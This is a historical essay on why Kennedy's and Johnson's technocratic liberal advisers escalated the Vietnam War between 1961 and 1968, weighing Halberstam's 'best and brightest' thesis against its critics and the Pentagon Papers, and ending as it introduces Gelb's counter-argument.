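# Technocratic liberal idealism and the escalation of the Vietnam War

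## Vietnam from 1961 to 1968: the decisions, the officials and the sources

Between 1961 and 1968 the United States turned an advisory mission of about a thousand men in South Vietnam into a war with more than half a million American troops. It aimed to keep South Vietnam, an anticommunist state that depended on American aid, from falling to communist North Vietnam and the insurgency it backed. American forces left in 1973, and North Vietnamese troops took Saigon, the southern capital, in April 1975.

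The officials who made the main decisions served two Democratic presidents, John F. Kennedy and Lyndon B. Johnson. Most of them were liberals, several had taught at leading universities, and admirers thought no abler group had ever governed the country. Historians have argued ever since about why people like these chose to fight in Vietnam. The journalist David Halberstam blamed their confidence, while others think the officials knew the odds of success were poor and went ahead anyway.

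### Why Vietnam mattered in Washington

Vietnam had little trade with the United States and posed no military threat to it. Its importance came from three ideas about the Cold War.

Containment was the American policy, begun in the late 1940s, of stopping communism from spreading to more countries. The diplomat George Kennan gave the policy its name in 1947, and President Harry Truman applied it first in Europe. After the communists won China's civil war in 1949 and North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, Truman extended it to Asia.

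The domino theory held that if one country fell to communism, its neighbors would follow, which was the reason for containing communism even in small places. President Dwight Eisenhower used the image of a row of dominoes at a press conference in April 1954, with Indochina (Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia) as the first piece. On this view, making a stand in Vietnam was easier than the alternative, which was making one later somewhere worse.

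Credibility is the belief of allies and enemies that a government will keep its commitments. An official could doubt that Thailand would fall after Saigon and still fear that a broken promise in Saigon would make American promises in Berlin less believable. Each new promise added to this worry. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* (2007) quotes a plan of March 24, 1965, in which John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, gave rough weights to the American aims. He gave 70 percent to avoiding a humiliating defeat "to our reputation as a guarantor," 20 percent to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to a better and freer life for the South Vietnamese. Officials also feared for their reputations at home. Republicans had spent years accusing Truman's Democrats of having "lost" China, and nobody in the Kennedy or Johnson administrations wanted to face the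 same charge over Vietnam.

### From advisers to half a million troops

American involvement began in 1950, when Truman started helping to pay for France's war against the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement under Ho Chi Minh. France lost in 1954, and the Geneva Accords of that year provisionally divided Vietnam into North and South, with elections to reunite it due in 1956. In the South, Eisenhower backed Ngo Dinh Diem, a Catholic nationalist, who refused to hold the elections. According to a New York Times summary, the Pentagon's secret history of the war found that Eisenhower's decisions gave his administration a "direct role in the ultimate breakdown of the Geneva settlement."

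By 1960 Diem faced an insurgency under the National Liberation Front, whose members the Americans called the Viet Cong. The accords also limited the number of American military advisers. The historian Edwin Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, gives the limit as 342, which Washington later got reinterpreted as 685. When Kennedy took office in January 1961, there were already 900 or 1,000 Americans in the country, and the government did not disclose the figure.

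Late in 1961 Kennedy sharply increased the number of American advisers. He refused to send the ground combat units that some of his own advisers wanted, but he did send pilots and other personnel who carried out operations themselves, without publicity. By the end of 1963, 16,300 Americans were in South Vietnam. According to the *Times* summary, the Pentagon's analysts concluded that Kennedy had turned a "limited-risk gamble" into a "broad commitment," leaving his successor to choose between more war and withdrawal.

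The United States also deepened its political commitment that year. Diem's repression of Buddhist protests destroyed Washington's remaining confidence in him. On August 29, 1963, the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, cabled that the United States was on a course toward Diem's overthrow "from which there is no respectable turning back." On October 30, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told Lodge that once a coup under responsible leadership had begun, its success was in the American interest. South Vietnamese generals began the coup two days later and killed Diem, and the administration professed surprise. Kennedy was assassinated within three weeks. Johnson inherited a client government that the United States had helped bring to power, and further coups soon weakened it further.

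Congress gave President Johnson the legal basis for a larger war in August 1964. On August 2 the American destroyer *Maddox* and North Vietnamese torpedo boats exchanged fire in the Gulf of Tonkin. The Americans apparently fired first and did not disclose it, according to Tufts University's *Vietnam*, a study of the war's civilian toll. On August 4 American ships reported a second attack, which most historians now think never took place. Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution on August 7, 416–0 in the House and 88–2 in the Senate. It allowed the president to take all necessary measures to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression, and Johnson never asked for a declaration of war.

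Johnson was running for election in the autumn of 1964 against Barry Goldwater, who the Democrats said would widen the war. In October he told voters that he was not about to send American boys to do what Asian boys ought to be doing for themselves. A month earlier McNaughton had drafted a contingency plan for actions that might provoke North Vietnam into a response, which would provide "good grounds for us to escalate if we wished."

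Johnson took the decisive steps between February and July 1965. On February 7 the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku, in the Central Highlands, and the U.S. Army's *50 years ago* traces the decision to bomb the North to that attack. The bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, began on March 2 and lasted until October 31, 1968. It was meant to slow the flow of men and supplies into the South and to push the North Vietnamese government into negotiating. Airfields needed guards, so in March two Marine battalions landed at Da Nang with orders only to defend the base there. Less than a month later Johnson changed their mission to allow "more active use," and the White House asked officials to avoid premature publicity. In July he approved a force of 44 battalions. Late that month, to the Defense Department's surprise, he decided against calling up the Reserve and the National Guard, so the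 Army had to grow by conscription instead.

The table shows how the war grew. The troop figures and bomb tonnages are from Moïse, and the counts of deaths from all causes are from the National Archives' *Vietnam War U.S. Military Fatal Casualty Statistics*.

| Year | US troops in South Vietnam, December 31 | US military deaths in the year | US bombs and other air munitions, all Indochina (tons) |
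|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 3,200 | 16 | no figure |
| 1962 | 11,300 | 53 | no figure |
| 1963 | 16,300 | 122 | no figure |
| 1964 | 23,300 | 216 | 3,440 |
| 1965 | 184,300 | 1,928 | 174,521 |
| 1966 | 385,300 | 6,350 | 439,856 |
| 1967 | 485,600 | 11,363 | 847,268 |
| 1968 | 536,100 | 16,899 | 1,259,227 |

Bomb tonnage from 1964 to 1968 totaled about 2.7 million, close to what the American and British air forces dropped in the European theater in the Second World War. About 60 percent of that tonnage fell on South Vietnam, the country the United States was defending.

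Late in 1967 Johnson began a public relations campaign to persuade Americans that the war was going well. ABC-CLIO's *Introduction* places the Tet offensive in the middle of that campaign. At the end of January 1968, during the lunar new year holiday, communist forces attacked all over South Vietnam. They lost heavily and held little of the ground they took, but the scale of the attack shocked a public that had just been told of progress. In late February General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for an increase from 506,000 men to about 732,000 by the end of the year. Johnson gave the request to a committee under Clark Clifford, his new secretary of defense. Drafts of the committee's March 4 report are in the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). In the end Johnson mobilized only 24,500 reservists and let the force grow to about 537,000.

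On March 31, 1968, Johnson announced that he would not run for reelection and that he was substantially reducing the level of hostilities. The air war nevertheless escalated the next month. Moïse's monthly figures show that the munitions used against North Vietnam rose from 10,698 tons in March to 19,705 in April. The total for Indochina rose by more than 15,000 tons, the largest monthly increase of Johnson's presidency. Escalation is commonly said to have ended with the speech, which is nearly right only for the ground war, where troop numbers peaked slightly higher, at 543,000, in April 1969.

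### The dead

The National Archives file records 58,220 American military deaths, 36,947 of them from 1961 to 1968. Some 21,000 Americans died after 1968, the year in which the escalation is supposed to have stopped. By Moïse's figures, hostile action killed about 64,000 South Vietnamese troops from 1965 to 1968, roughly twice the American number. The present Vietnamese government counts 1.1 million communist soldiers dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war. Moïse considers these rough estimates, but not obviously inconsistent with the American claim of 851,000 killed from 1965 to 1972.

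The total number of Vietnamese deaths is very uncertain. Charles Hirschman and two other demographers estimated between 791,000 and 1,141,000 war deaths from 1965 to 1975, as Tufts University recounts. They used a small 1991 survey in four localities, in which Vietnamese people reported the deaths of their parents and siblings. *Fifty years of violent war deaths from Vietnam to Bosnia* (Obermeyer, Murray and Gakidou, 2008) drew on larger national surveys, and Jessica Berman of Voice of America reported its figure for Vietnam as 3.8 million. That study covers a longer period, 1955 to 2002, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Estimates of civilian deaths in South Vietnam alone range from about 195,000 to 415,000, the latter from a US Senate subcommittee.

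### The officials

Kennedy became president at 43. He had studied at Harvard, commanded a torpedo boat in World War II, served fourteen years in Congress and won a Pulitzer Prize for a book on political courage. He recruited from universities, foundations and large companies, and he liked quick, unsentimental talkers. Johnson kept most of these recruits when he took over. He had a degree from a teachers' college in Texas and had been perhaps the most effective majority leader in the Senate's history. His Great Society program of civil rights laws, health insurance and antipoverty spending was going through Congress in the same months of 1965 that he sent combat troops to Vietnam.

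Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to early 1968, had studied economics at Berkeley and taught at Harvard Business School. During the Second World War he applied statistical analysis to managing Army Air Forces operations, and he later rose to become president of the Ford Motor Company. He wanted briefings full of numbers and had, in Moïse's words, "a startling ability to remember them."

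Bundy, national security adviser until 1966, had been the star of his class at Yale. Harvard made him dean of its Faculty of Arts and Sciences at 34, though he had no doctorate. His successor, Walt Rostow, had graduated from Yale at 19, gone to Oxford as a Rhodes scholar and become an economic historian at MIT. Rostow's best-known book, *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), described the stages through which poor countries become modern, and he regarded communism as a disease of the transition between stages.

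Dean Rusk was secretary of state for all eight years. He grew up poor in Georgia, and he too won a Rhodes scholarship. He served on the Army staff in Asia during the Second World War, handled Far Eastern affairs at the State Department under Truman and then ran the Rockefeller Foundation. McNaughton was a Harvard law professor before he became McNamara's closest adviser on Vietnam. He died in an air crash in July 1967. George Ball, under secretary of state until 1966, was a lawyer who had advised the French during their own Indochina war and helped direct the official survey of what Allied bombing did to Germany. He argued against sending troops for longer than any other senior civilian.

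### Technocratic liberalism and Niebuhr's irony

These careers fitted technocratic liberalism, a widespread belief of the period that trained experts using reason, data and government power could solve social and political problems at home and abroad. EBSCO's *Halberstam publishes The Best and the Brightest* describes a mid-century sense that quantified, objective knowledge could solve even long-standing problems, and presents McNamara as its emblem. Kennedy applied this belief to domestic policy in a 1962 speech at Yale, saying that the country's economic problems were now matters of practical management more than of ideology. In April 1965, a month after the bombing began, Johnson extended it to foreign policy by offering Southeast Asia a billion dollars for development, including dams on the Mekong River to rival those the New Deal had built in Tennessee.

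The Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, himself an anticommunist, had been attacking this faith since the 1930s. Carnegie Endowment's *The Humility of Restraint* (2021) describes his quarrel with the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that what the world lacked most was scientific reasoning and that education would supply it. In *The Irony of American History* (1952), Niebuhr turned this criticism on his own country's "dreams of managing history," and thought it fortunate that nobody had given political power to its would-be "philosopher-scientist-kings." He called a failure ironic if it looked like bad luck but came from a hidden defect in the actor's own virtue, strength or wisdom. Gilpin's *Irony as the Form of Wisdom, and Its Limit* quotes his definition, in which virtue turns into vice, strength into weakness and security into insecurity, and "wisdom becomes folly because it does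 not know its own limits." The actor is partly responsible for an ironic failure, unlike a mere misfortune, but does not knowingly choose the harm. In tragedy, as Crisis Magazine explains, someone accepts guilt for the sake of a greater good. Wisdom has to be real before it can become folly in Niebuhr's sense, so he had in mind an able person who carries a sound method past the point where it works.

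### The Pentagon Papers

Much of what historians know about the officials' private reasoning comes from a study that McNamara ordered while the war was still growing. According to the final report of the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) Vietnam Task Force (1969), he ordered it on June 17, 1967, and his guidance was that it be "encyclopedic and objective." Leslie Gelb, a Pentagon official of about 30, ran the study. He was initially given six people and three months to answer about a hundred questions, some about history and others about current matters such as the reliability of the enemy body count. The work took a year and a half and 36 people, who stayed four months each on average. Half were serving officers, and the rest were civilian officials and scholars. In *Interview I*, an oral history for the Johnson Library, Gelb (1984) admitted that he "really didn't know" what he was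 doing and that very few of the staff were trained historians.

McNamara's purpose in commissioning the study remains unclear. He later said he wanted a record for scholars. Johnson and Rusk, whom he had not told about it, suspected that he was gathering ammunition for his friend Robert Kennedy, who ran for president in 1968. Gelb said in 1984 that he still did not know. When Gelb brought the finished volumes to McNamara, by then at the World Bank, McNamara told him to take them back.

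The study came to about 7,000 pages of narrative and documents. Gelb counted 43 volumes in his covering letter, and Prados (2011), in *National Archives (NARA) Releases Pentagon Papers!*, explains that the common figure of 47 includes four additional volumes on diplomacy. Only fifteen copies existed. Two went to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, where Daniel Ellsberg had access to them. Ellsberg was a former assistant to McNaughton and had briefly helped write the study. He had turned against the war, and from October 1969 he carried the volumes out at night in his briefcase and photocopied them. After several politicians declined to take them, he gave most of the set to Neil Sheehan of *The New York Times*, which began publishing the material on June 13, 1971. The Nixon administration won a temporary court order against the paper, which the Supreme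 Court lifted on June 30. The government did not release the complete text until 2011.

Gelb's team had no White House files for the study and could not interview the people who made the decisions. Morton Halperin, who supervised the project, said the restrictions were meant to keep Rostow from learning of the study and getting Johnson to cancel it. The papers came mainly from McNamara's and McNaughton's offices, with some from the CIA and the State Department, so they cover the Pentagon's civilians most fully and the president, who made the final decisions, least.

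Gelb's judgment of this gap has changed over time. In the 1969 letter he wrote that distortions were sure to "abound." In 1984 he thought the loss small, because most memoranda to Johnson had started in other departments and his team had those. He said the team lacked the notes that Bundy and Rostow attached to them, and whatever Rusk told the president in person. In a later interview for WNYC Studios' *What The Press Missed About the Pentagon Papers*, he called the idea that the study was a definitive history "just plain wrong." The harsher judgment seems safer, because advisers use covering notes to tell a president what to make of the attached documents, and because historians have since the 1990s had recordings of Johnson's telephone calls, in which he talks about the war in ways that no departmental file could capture.

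### Halberstam's book

*The New York Times* sent David Halberstam to Saigon as a reporter in 1962, when he was 28. His reports that the war was going badly annoyed Kennedy so much that he suggested the paper's publisher move Halberstam elsewhere. The publisher refused, and Halberstam won a Pulitzer Prize in 1964. In a 1965 book he still counted Vietnam among the few countries truly vital to American interests. By 1969 he had changed his mind, and he published a long, hostile profile of Bundy in *Harper's Magazine*. Writing it made him want to know how a whole group of men like Bundy had come to escalate the war, and he spent the next few years on *The Best and the Brightest*, which appeared in 1972.

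*The Best and the Brightest*, by David Halberstam, is a history of the escalation with portraits of the men involved. Each portrait covers one man's family, schooling and rise in five or ten pages, at the point where he begins to matter to the story. The title has since become a common phrase for talented people who fail, but Halberstam argues more specifically that confidence and ignorance of Vietnam drove the escalation. He relied mostly on interviews, about five hundred by his own count, and did not name his sources. The Pentagon Papers came out while he was still writing. Leslie Gelb, who directed that study, had warned in his covering letter that his team was certain to make mistakes without people's memories, but that using them might have misled it as well. Halberstam's interviews carried that second risk, because he conducted them around 1970, when nearly everyone in Washington had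 reason to remember having had doubts.

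## The case that confident brilliance caused the escalation

Halberstam thought the war would prove the worst American tragedy since the Civil War. The Harvard Crimson's *David Halberstam Scores U.S. Advisers on Vietnam* (1972) reports a talk at Harvard that year in which he attributed the war to a mixture of fear and arrogance. The fear was of another accusation like that of losing China, which Senator Joseph McCarthy and other Republicans had turned into talk of treason.

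In Halberstam's argument, arrogance explains why the advisers did not look for a way out of the war. Had they only been frightened, they might have looked for a quiet exit from a war they expected to lose. But they believed they could manage the war, so they had little reason to look for one. This is the only half of his explanation that concerns brilliance, and it made the title *The Best and the Brightest* famous.

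### How Kennedy chose his advisers

According to Halberstam, Kennedy complained after the 1960 election that he had learned a lot about politicians in five years of campaigning but had met hardly anyone who could run a government. In *Address at the Dedman College of Southern Methodist University*, Kennedy's brother-in-law Sargent Shriver recalled that Kennedy wanted the talent search that followed to find the best and the brightest, tough-minded and dedicated people, whatever their politics. Shriver went to see McGeorge Bundy early in the search. Once the appointments began, journalists kept count of the Rhodes scholars among the appointees.

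Halberstam thought a search like this rewards people who quickly make a strong impression. His favorite story in the book, which is included in Goodreads' *The Best and the Brightest Quotes*, is about Lyndon Johnson and his mentor Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House. After his first cabinet meeting as vice president, Johnson told Rayburn how extraordinary the new men were. Rayburn replied that he would feel a lot better "if just one of them had run for sheriff once." Halberstam thought the remark showed the difference between intelligence, by which he meant quickness with ideas and words, and wisdom, which comes from hard and often bitter experience.

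McNamara is Halberstam's best case of a man whose earlier success had taught him to trust his methods anywhere. He had been president of Ford for 51 days when Kennedy sent for him, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Unlike Cheney, at least McNamara tried to atone for his crimes*, and Henry Ford II wrote that he knew of nobody in America better qualified to run the Defense Department. *Summer Reading* (Petzold, 2007) reproduces the opening of Halberstam's portrait, which describes McNamara's slicked-down hair, early bedtimes and mountain climbing. "A fat McNamara was as hard to imagine as an uncertain one," Halberstam wrote. He also accused McNamara of inventing statistics in arguments with George Ball, whose staff would spend the next day searching for the source and sometimes find none. In Halberstam's account, McNamara did this with a clear conscience because he was sure of the cause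 and sure that he was serving it well. Halberstam named no source for the accusation, which is serious enough to need one.

Dean Rusk fits the pattern badly. Halberstam himself writes that in choosing a secretary of state the Kennedys looked for the man who drew the fewest objections, "everybody's number-two choice." So brilliance was not their main criterion for the most important foreign policy post, and they passed over Chester Bowles, a liberal who thought poverty and hunger more dangerous than the Russians. The strongest version of the thesis has to argue that Rusk's caution left room for quicker men to take the lead.

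In *American Mandarins* (The American Scholar, 2022), written for the book's fiftieth anniversary, the historian of technology Edward Tenner asks whether the quicker men deserved their reputation. He points to older, equally eminent members of the same establishment who had doubts about Vietnam. Benjamin Cohen, one of the great legal draftsmen of the New Deal, opposed intervention. John McCloy, who had been American high commissioner in Germany, refused to become ambassador in Saigon, though Johnson browbeat him at length and called him yellow. If men like these could foresee the trouble, brilliance alone cannot have blinded anyone to it. Tenner suspects that unbroken success did, since people who have never failed "come to ignore their own fallibility."

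Others denied that the advisers were brilliant at all. A *Partisan Review* column, *The Best and the Brainiest* (1973), called their brilliance a myth and described most of them as academic experts who had never shown broad political knowledge. The novelist Mary McCarthy, reviewing the book in *The New York Review of Books* in January 1973, thought Kennedy's professors compared poorly with Franklin Roosevelt's. She described Kennedy's, apart from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, as "mostly pale fish out of university think tanks."

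Halberstam could answer that he never meant the title as praise and that his critics were making his own point about wisdom. But if a wise man is simply one who would have stayed out of Vietnam, then the men who went in were unwise by definition, and the book explains nothing. The thesis has content only if ability means something an observer could have checked in 1961, such as academic record, career and standing among colleagues. The group was exceptional by those measures. Halberstam's claim is then that a team chosen on such measures is more likely than an ordinary one to make this kind of mistake, which is surprising and could be false.

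### The quick and the well informed

The charge of contempt for specialists rests on the portrait of Bundy. Halberstam wrote that Bundy had no doubt about his ability to handle the world, and that Kennedy's men were united by a belief that "sheer intelligence and rationality could answer and solve anything." The diplomat Richard Holbrooke, then a young official in Vietnam, saw something of this at a dinner in Saigon. In his recollection, quoted in *Best and brightest McGeorge Bundy* (2008), the other guests were far less intelligent than Bundy but lived in the country and knew things he did not. When they could not express their views quickly and cleverly, Bundy cut them off or ignored them.

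Holbrooke's account covers one evening, which he recalled long afterward, when he had already written an essay arguing that the smartest man in the room is not always right. James Thomson, who worked for Bundy at the White House, thought the obituaries had made Bundy too simple a hawk (*A Memory of McGeorge Bundy*, 1996). Still, Holbrooke did not rely on anonymous informants, as Halberstam did, and he describes the exact mechanism the thesis requires, in which Bundy lost information because of the way people delivered it.

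Many of the more deliberate experts had left government before the quick-thinking men arrived. Accusations in the McCarthy years ended the careers of the State Department China specialists John Paton Davies, John Service and Edmund Clubb. Davies had understood that the United States could not stop the Chinese revolution, and his superiors punished him for it. Halberstam gave him a long chapter because he believed that in a healthier society, Davies or someone like him might have been the assistant secretary handling Asia when the Vietnam decisions came up. The men who got those jobs had accepted a rigid anticommunism as a condition of serving.

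The cause of the government's ignorance predated Kennedy's team and had nothing to do with brilliance. If Halberstam is right, the team made matters worse by not noticing that ignorance. Its members were used to mastering any subject from a good briefing, so they had no reason to think that understanding Vietnam took a decade in Asia.

Halberstam argued that the men at the top failed to see that the war in the South was a revolutionary war, and that the communists "held title to the revolution" because they had led the fight that drove out the French. He thought this explained why communist soldiers would fight and die when Saigon's would not, and why communist leaders were more capable. According to the passage in Petzold, the intelligence agencies took this into account, which made their estimates quite accurate, but the men at the top never did. Halberstam suggests that they missed it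 because seeing the enemy as nationalists might have meant asking whether the United States was on the wrong side, not because they were stupid.

Halberstam also claimed that the military destroyed the careers of officials who reported bad news. Mary McCarthy checked two of his examples in *Who's Who*. General Robert York, whose pessimistic report the command suppressed in 1963, had since risen to lieutenant general and commanded an airborne corps at Fort Bragg. David Nes, a diplomat who had angered the commanding general in Saigon, had moved to a more senior post in Cairo. Halberstam returned to the subject in a speech transcribed by the JFK Library (2006), saying that of the colonels and lieutenant colonels who told the truth, "not one of them got a star." The claim in his book was too broad, but this narrower one may well be right, since York was already a general and Nes was a civilian.

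### Whether anyone could have chosen otherwise

Mary McCarthy's main complaint was that Halberstam does not decide whether the decisions he describes were inevitable. He tells much of the story in what she called the Future Past, in which Bundy "would tell friends" something and stories "would surface," so that every event seems to be heading for a fixed end. Yet he keeps regretting that Kennedy did not pick Bowles, or that Johnson did not listen to Ball. She also doubted that his heroes offered much of an alternative, since the compromise Ball put to Johnson in 1965 would have kept on bombing North Vietnam outside the Hanoi and Haiphong area.

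Halberstam could fairly reply that an outcome can be very likely given the people in charge and still be avoidable with others. He never put it so neatly, but the position is coherent and he probably held it. It does commit him to showing that Bowles or Davies would have behaved differently under the same political fear, which no number of interviews could establish. His critic Mary McCarthy ended her review by admitting to a gloomy sense that Vietnam was unavoidable, because a revolution anywhere challenged the American economic system. She disputed the idea that the character of a few gifted men had much to do with it.

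She attributed the escalation to ideology rather than character. She wrote that what came to Washington in 1961 was "not brains and birth but packaged ideology," produced in departments of political science, and that the advisers' overconfidence came from "a faith in the factuality of the social sciences." Her explanation is close to what technocratic liberalism means, but it doesn't depend on the advisers' brilliance. If she was right, duller people with the same training would have escalated the war too.

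The critic Alan Jacobs, who admires the book, unintentionally raises another difficulty. His blog essay, also titled *The Best and the Brightest*, praises Halberstam for showing how men with vastly different personalities, among them Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and Kennedy, all got caught up in a situation that seemed to have its own momentum. But if such different men all got caught up in it, their personalities explain less than Halberstam's portraits suggest.

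### The plan to build a modern Vietnam

The ideology Mary McCarthy had in mind is easiest to see in Walt Rostow. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, subtitled *A Non-Communist Manifesto*, he argued that every society moves along a single path. In a traditional society, output per person can't rise above a low level. The society then acquires the preconditions for growth, such as roads, a national state and a class of people willing to invest. During what Rostow called take-off, investment climbs from about 5 percent of national income to more than 10 percent, a few leading industries stimulate the others, and growth becomes normal. A long drive to maturity follows, then an age of high mass consumption, which the United States had reached first.

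Rostow drew military conclusions from this economic history. He saw communism as a disease of the transition because he believed a country at that stage had lost its old order without yet gaining the benefits of the new one. In June 1961 he told graduates of the Army's special warfare school at Fort Bragg that communists were "the scavengers of the modernization process." His remedy was to speed the country through the transition with aid while using force to hold off the guerrillas. By 1964 he was also using the theory to argue for bombing, on the grounds that Ho Chi Minh had an industrial complex to protect and was no longer a guerrilla fighter with nothing to lose.

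Nothing in this scheme required much knowledge of Vietnam. Halberstam thought the war against France explained everything, but Rostow learned little from it beyond which stage the country was in. He is better evidence for the thesis than McNamara because his confidence came directly from his scholarship, which also gave him a reason not to ask about the particular place. In Halberstam's account, Rostow told Daniel Ellsberg that victory was near and that the charts were very good. Time's *The Best and the Brightest by David Halberstam* (2011) describes the general failing as a steadfast faith in Pentagon models despite contradictory reports. Rostow kept some of that faith. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with W. W. (Walt Whitman) Rostow, 1981* (1981), he said that he had been "relatively optimistic" about the war toward the end of 1967, weeks before the Tet offensive.

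The largest attempt to put such ideas into practice was the strategic hamlet program, which began early in 1962. To cut the Viet Cong off from food, recruits and information, South Vietnam's government would gather the rural population into fortified settlements, each with a ditch, a fence and its own militia. Villagers would elect a council and get a school, a clinic, fertilizer and credit, all meant to make them feel that the government in Saigon was theirs. Robert Thompson, a British official who had helped defeat communist guerrillas in Malaya, contributed much of the method. Diem's brother Ngo Dinh Nhu ran the program, and Roger Hilsman, then head of intelligence at the State Department, championed it in Washington.

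The strategic hamlet program went wrong in its first operation. The Pentagon Papers describe how officials persuaded 70 families north of Saigon to move in March 1962. Troops then forced out another 135 and burned the old houses. The more than 200 families included only 120 men of fighting age, which suggests that the others had joined the Viet Cong. The South Vietnamese government continued the program anyway. By the end of September it claimed to have finished 3,225 of 11,316 planned hamlets, with a third of the population living in them, and by the following summer it claimed more than 7,000.

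Many of these hamlets had little more than a fence. Villagers had to build them without pay, often away from their fields and family graves, and much of the promised aid never came. Colonel Pham Ngoc Thao, who helped oversee the work and urged more speed, was secretly a communist agent. The program collapsed after the coup against Diem. In December 1963 an American adviser in Long An, the province just south of Saigon, reported that the Viet Cong, the inhabitants or both had destroyed about three quarters of its 200 hamlets since the summer.

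The historian Michael Latham made the Strategic Hamlet Program a central case in *Modernization as Ideology* (2000), a study of social science in Kennedy's foreign policy. Latham found that American planners imagined the Vietnamese peasant as passive, without real political loyalties, and waiting for someone to organize him. They therefore assumed that a well-run hamlet would create loyalty, and had no reason to ask why some peasants already preferred the other side. The planners learned little from failure because they blamed Diem's officials for poor execution and kept the theory. Latham calls the theory an ideology for this reason, and traces it to much older American ideas about a mission to improve other peoples.

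Philip Catton's *Diem's Final Failure* (2002), which also draws on Vietnamese sources, argues that Diem and Nhu had a program of their own. They wanted self-reliant villages that would make the country less dependent on American money, and they often resisted American advice about how to create them. The brothers decided where the hamlets went and how fast they were built, so they bear at least as much blame as Rostow for the hamlet program's collapse. The program is still good evidence of what Washington was ready to believe, because Hilsman and others adopted a plan to rearrange the lives of millions of farmers within about two years and thought it practical.

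Johnson's offer to develop the Mekong came from the same hopes, though his experience was different. He had grown up in a part of Texas where farms had no electricity until New Deal dams supplied it, and he had fought for those dams as a young congressman. On April 7, 1965, at Johns Hopkins University, he said the United States was ready for "unconditional discussions" and that North Vietnam could share in the region's development once there was peace. He put Eugene Black, a former president of the World Bank, in charge of the American effort. Afterward he told his aide Bill Moyers that Ho Chi Minh couldn't turn him down.

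Hanoi's prime minister answered the next day with four points, including an American withdrawal and a settlement of the South's affairs according to the program of the National Liberation Front. Johnson's speech was partly meant to make the bombing easier to defend, since allies and critics at home were pressing him to negotiate. But the remark to Moyers suggests that he also meant the offer. He was bargaining as he would have with a senator who wanted a dam, but his opponents had been fighting for twenty years over who should govern the country. Halberstam noticed that officials almost never asked whether the Vietnamese might be better off under Ho. Generous men found this especially hard to ask because they believed their own plans would do Vietnam so much good.

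### McNamara's memoir

McNamara published *In Retrospect* in 1995, after saying very little about the war for more than two decades. It strongly supports Halberstam on ignorance. McNamara recalled telling Kennedy "I am not qualified" when offered the Defense Department, and Kennedy replying that there were no schools for defense secretaries or for presidents either. McNamara had never visited Indochina and did not understand its history, language, culture or values. In the text reposted as *We were wrong terribly wrong*, he said the same was true, to varying degrees, of Kennedy, Rusk, Bundy and General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, and he called the region they were setting policy for "terra incognita."

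He was just as frank about the reasoning. The May 1995 review of his memoir in The New York Review of Books highlights his admission that nobody had properly asked five questions. Would the fall of South Vietnam bring down all of Southeast Asia? Would that gravely threaten the West? What kind of war might develop, conventional or guerrilla? Could American troops win it alongside the South Vietnamese? And shouldn't the government have known the answers before it committed any troops? These are elementary questions, and it seems odd that a man famous for rigorous analysis didn't ask them properly.

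The Christian Science Monitor's *The Lessons of Vietnam* prints the lessons McNamara drew. He wrote that he and his colleagues had seen in the South Vietnamese a thirst for freedom and democracy that reflected America's experience more than Vietnam's, and had underestimated the power of nationalism. Later in the list, he came about as close as he ever did to endorsing the charge of arrogance when he conceded that they had overestimated what high-technology forces could do against a highly motivated popular movement, and had failed to recognize that the American people and their leaders were not omniscient.

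McNamara and Halberstam disagreed about who was to blame for the leaders' ignorance. McNamara said the government had no experts for its leaders to consult because the purges of the 1950s had removed them. Halberstam had written about those purges himself, but he did not accept them as an excuse. In his 2006 speech he called McNamara's claim that the leaders could not get the information they wanted a "blood libel" on the young Americans who had sent that information, and he described McNamara as "the chief messenger slayer of the era." Halberstam has the stronger case here. Mary McCarthy had noted from the Pentagon Papers that the CIA's estimates were generally quite accurate, so the knowledge was available within the government.

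The memoir is also weaker evidence than it first appears because, by 1995, ignorance was the least damaging fault McNamara could admit to. A man who did not know what would happen is less guilty than one who did. Halberstam warned in his review, reprinted in The Daily Mirror's *Robert S. McNamara* (2009), that what was missing from the book was as telling as what was in it. Bundy's late reflections were not written for sale. According to Holbrooke's account in *The Doves Were Right* (Sullivan, 2008), Bundy began scribbling notes to himself in the margins of his old memos in 1995. In one note he admitted to "mistakes of perception, recommendation and execution." Holbrooke found these notes far more persuasive than McNamara's analysis. They too put mistaken perception first, but a note that the doves were right does not show how confident Bundy had been when he disagreed with them.

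### What should be true if Halberstam is right

Halberstam told his audience in 2006 that nothing released since 1972 had changed his conclusions. If those conclusions are right, the private memoranda and telephone calls of 1964 and 1965 should show senior advisers giving good odds of success when they recommended bombing and troops. Public optimism proves little, because a government at war has other reasons to sound cheerful. Halberstam held, for instance, that Johnson would not have escalated without Taylor's assurances. If the advisers mostly expected to fail, as the historian Fredrik Logevall contends, then arrogance cannot have caused the escalation in the way Halberstam claimed. McNamara's private doubts while in office also count against Halberstam's account, unless they came only after the main decisions.

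If confident brilliance caused the escalation, we would also expect people who knew Vietnam to have forecast better than the principals, which seems to be true, and the principals to have dismissed them for being slow, junior or unfashionable. Unused good advice would not by itself show intellectual pride, because a president could believe an accurate forecast and still go to war for fear of the next election.

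The boldest implication of this argument is that abler teams should do worse. Eisenhower's cabinet of businessmen and lawyers, which was not known for brilliance, declined to fight for the French in 1954, while Kennedy's and Johnson's professors sent first advisers and then an army. This comparison supports Halberstam only if it leaves out what Eisenhower's men did after 1954. DiEugenio (2011), in *Halberstam’s ‘Best-Brightest’ Blunder*, a strongly partisan defense of Kennedy, points out that they had already tied the United States to Diem, a story that Halberstam tells in less than two pages. A fair test would need groups of different ability facing much the same choice under the same pressures, which a single war can hardly provide.

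## The case that officials knew the odds and the system worked

After a year and a half directing the Pentagon Papers, Leslie Gelb reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Halberstam. He decided that the officials who escalated the war had mostly understood how badly it was going, and had escalated for that reason. He first made this argument in a 1971 Foreign Policy article, "Vietnam: The System Worked," and then began expanding it into a book, which the political scientist Richard Betts completed when Gelb moved to other jobs.

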